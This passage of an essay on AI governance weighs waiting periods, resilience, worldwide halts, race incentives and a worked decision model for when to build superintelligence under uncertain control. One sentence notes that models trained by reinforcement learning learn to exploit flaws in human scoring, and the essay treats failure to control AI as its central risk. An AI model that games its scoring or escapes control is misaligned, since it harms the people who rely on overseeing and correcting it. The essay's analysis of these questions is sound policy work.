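Amodei also wants thresholds, along with a waiting period before developers may use a new model to improve later ones. He suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports the idea but doubts that it would achieve much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the longer period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days by about two weeks. He thinks that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs. Still, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the estimates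 would have to be wrong by a huge factor for these delays to be enough.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, and he objected, "You need to stop the car!" After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His comparison fits if the edge is near and nobody can see it. A threshold policy depends on people seeing far enough ahead to brake in time.

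### Partial safeguards and a more resilient society

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both camps about what is needed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Their evidence is mostly historical. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that keeping control of AI requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

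Resilience doesn't require anyone to control every model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. When someone asks an AI model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether they are a criminal or a salesman, so the better defences are email filters and web browsers that catch the message later. Defences like these already exist and work fairly well, which is strong evidence that this part of the remedy is feasible. They also work against stolen models and models from countries that ignore a treaty.

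Resilience measures are much less useful against a disaster that nobody survives, because societies learn to withstand a threat such as phishing by experiencing it many times. Relying on these measures therefore assumes that change will be slow enough for people to notice harm and adapt. If AI research speeds up sharply, institutions may have months to do what usually takes them decades.

### From "a ban is infeasible" to "no ban is needed"

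Some people make the opposite mistake and conclude that a halt is unnecessary because nobody could enforce one. They assume that if a halt is not feasible, it is not needed. This is logically equivalent to the assumption behind the hopeful inference, that if a halt is needed, it is feasible. Anyone who rejects the hopeful inference therefore has to reject this one too.

Even if ought implies can, the need to control AI does not show that AI can be controlled. If governments can't achieve a worldwide halt, the principle implies that they have no duty to achieve one. The danger is still just as great, because it depends on what the AI systems can do and what they aim at, and failing to agree on a treaty changes neither.

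Few writers state the mistaken inference openly. More often they list "infeasible" beside other objections, so readers can't easily tell which objection the conclusion depends on. Amodei, for example, gives all his reasons for rejecting a pause in a single sentence: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI has great benefits, and "it is possible to build AI safely". Losing the benefits would be a drawback of stopping, and if AI can be built safely, a permanent halt is unnecessary. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and only if those states would refuse to stop as well. He accepts that Anthropic could stop, so he must mean that it is infeasible to stop everybody. Lifland answers that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he thinks it should go on as slowly as it could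 without losing its lead. Negotiators can find out whether China would agree.

Some people admit that survival might require restraint but oppose it anyway. Carlsmith says their position, for cases where survival does require it, amounts to "our plan is to die". He doesn't think this settles the matter, because restraint might concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments the lead. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *How to not build AGI* (2025) that AI as capable as people "is not inevitable". Others accept that a slowdown may be impossible but still look for safeguards. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, for example, looks for a form of oversight that doesn't need the industry's permission.

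One can also oppose a pause without making either mistake. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause would scare off investors and could prevent superintelligence from ever arriving, which would be "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". People who expect superintelligence to cure ageing may find this persuasive. Its premises are about what would be lost by stopping, so they don't change how large the risk is.

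#### A race that nobody has to run

A safeguard can also become infeasible because people believe it is. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back.

To see what follows, suppose that your country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 60, a shared one at 80, and extinction at zero. (These values are invented.) Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. Your country's expected results are:

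| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 72 | 24 |
| You rush | 50 | 37 |

You do better by matching the rival, whether it holds back or rushes. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you think there is more than a 37 percent chance that the rival will hold back too. A government that announces that its rival will never stop gives the rival a reason to keep rushing. Inspections that are far from perfect could be enough if they raised each side's confidence that the other will hold back above 37 percent.

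The result changes if the rival doesn't believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at zero expects 100 from rushing alone and 80 from holding back, so it will rush whatever you do. Carlsmith himself warns about this. Evidence about the risk would then help a treaty more than better inspections would.

### Comparing real arrangements with real ones

People often dismiss a remedy by pointing out its flaws, as if the alternative had none. The economist Harold Demsetz criticised this habit in "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969). Kenneth Arrow, also an economist, had argued that free markets spend too little on invention. Demsetz replied that this doesn't show that a government would do better, because governments make mistakes too. He gave the name "nirvana approach" to treating a choice as one between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional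 arrangement", and he wanted economists to compare arrangements that people could have.

Both sides of the AI debate can break this rule. Someone who argues that "a treaty would leak, so we should rely on safeguards" is comparing a real treaty with ideal safeguards. Someone who argues that "companies' safeguards fail, so we should have a treaty" is comparing real safeguards with an ideal treaty. A fair comparison would put a treaty that misses some hidden clusters next to a monitor that misses some harmful acts. Demsetz's warning doesn't justify leaving things as they are, because the comparison should also include new institutions that governments could set up, such as an inspection agency, with their likely faults.

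### When a partial remedy makes things worse

When an ideal is out of reach, getting as close to it as possible is not always best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An ideal economy meets a list of conditions, and they proved that if one condition can't be met, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others.

A polluting monopoly is the standard example. Suppose buyers will take Q units of a product at a price of 100 − Q, the product costs nothing to make, and each unit causes 40 worth of pollution. The total benefit to society is then 60Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 60 units. A monopolist sells 50 units to maximise its profit, for a benefit of 1,750. Competition would cut the price to zero and raise sales to 100 units, for a benefit of only 1,000. Monopoly and pollution are both faults, but ending the monopoly without dealing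 with the pollution makes society worse off.

A limit on perplexity could go wrong in the same way. Ideally, companies would restrain both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If they restrain only pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn to exploit flaws in how people score them, and end up with models that are equally capable but harder to trust. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it used similar reasoning about a careful company pausing alone.

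The theorem of the second best doesn't imply that partial measures usually do harm. Better protection against model theft probably helps whether or not anyone slows down. People have to work out each case separately, and a company that cites the theorem to justify skipping a costly measure should still show them its calculation.

### A worked decision

How good do the chances of control have to be before it makes sense to go ahead? Suppose that a government has to decide whether its leading developer may build a superintelligence now or must wait. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let p be the chance that control succeeds if the developer builds now, and w the chance that it succeeds after a wait. Let L be the loss if control fails, and W the cost of waiting, such as cures that arrive later. Then

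expected loss from building now = (1 − p) × L

expected loss from waiting = W + (1 − w) × L

Building now is better only if p is greater than w − W/L. The table gives this threshold for w = 95 percent.

| Situation | Loss if control fails (L) | Cost of waiting (W) | Build now only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 50 | 90% |
| Waiting costs four times as much | 1,000 | 200 | 75% |
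| Waiting costs twelve times as much | 1,000 | 600 | 35% |
| Failure is ten times as bad | 10,000 | 50 | 94.5% |
| Society can repair most of the damage | 100 | 50 | 45% |

wolajacy's fear that a pause would become permanent belongs in the cost of waiting. If it is right, the government should accept a lower chance of success. The last row shows what resilience can do, provided that the disaster is one that society could recover from. When the loss is enormous, the flipping point comes close to 95 percent, and almost the only thing that matters is whether waiting would improve the odds.

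So far the example assumes that the halt holds worldwide. Suppose instead that it holds with probability h, and that if it fails, a careless rival builds the system with a 60 percent chance of controlling it. In the starting case, the flipping point falls from 90 percent when h is 1 to 72.5 percent when h is 0.5, and to 55 percent when h is 0.

At that last figure, a government that gives its own developer a 60 percent chance of success should let it build, even though this leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. Building has become the least bad option because a halt is infeasible, but the situation is much worse than it would have been if a halt had worked.

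The burden of proof matters when nobody knows p. In the earlier case, where the halt is certain to hold and the flipping point is 90 percent, suppose some experts estimate p at 70 percent and others at 95. On the same evidence, the developer builds if it may do so unless critics prove that p is below 90 percent, but waits if it must first prove that p is above 90 percent.

The permissive rule does more harm when it is wrong than the cautious rule does. If p is really 70 percent, building now has an expected loss of 300 and waiting has one of 100, so the permissive rule adds 200 to the expected loss. If p is really 95 percent, building has an expected loss of 50 and waiting still has one of 100, so the cautious rule adds 50. The government would therefore have to be more than 80 percent sure of the higher estimate before letting the developer build.

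The developer should also bear the burden of proof because it knows most about its own system. If it may build until someone else proves the danger, it benefits from not looking for problems. Having to prove its case gives it a reason to run tests and publish the results. People who want a government to rely on a halt should have to produce evidence too. If h is 20 percent, the flipping point is 62 percent, and a government that took the halt for granted would turn down a developer with an 80 percent chance of success and leave a rival with a 60 percent chance to build instead.
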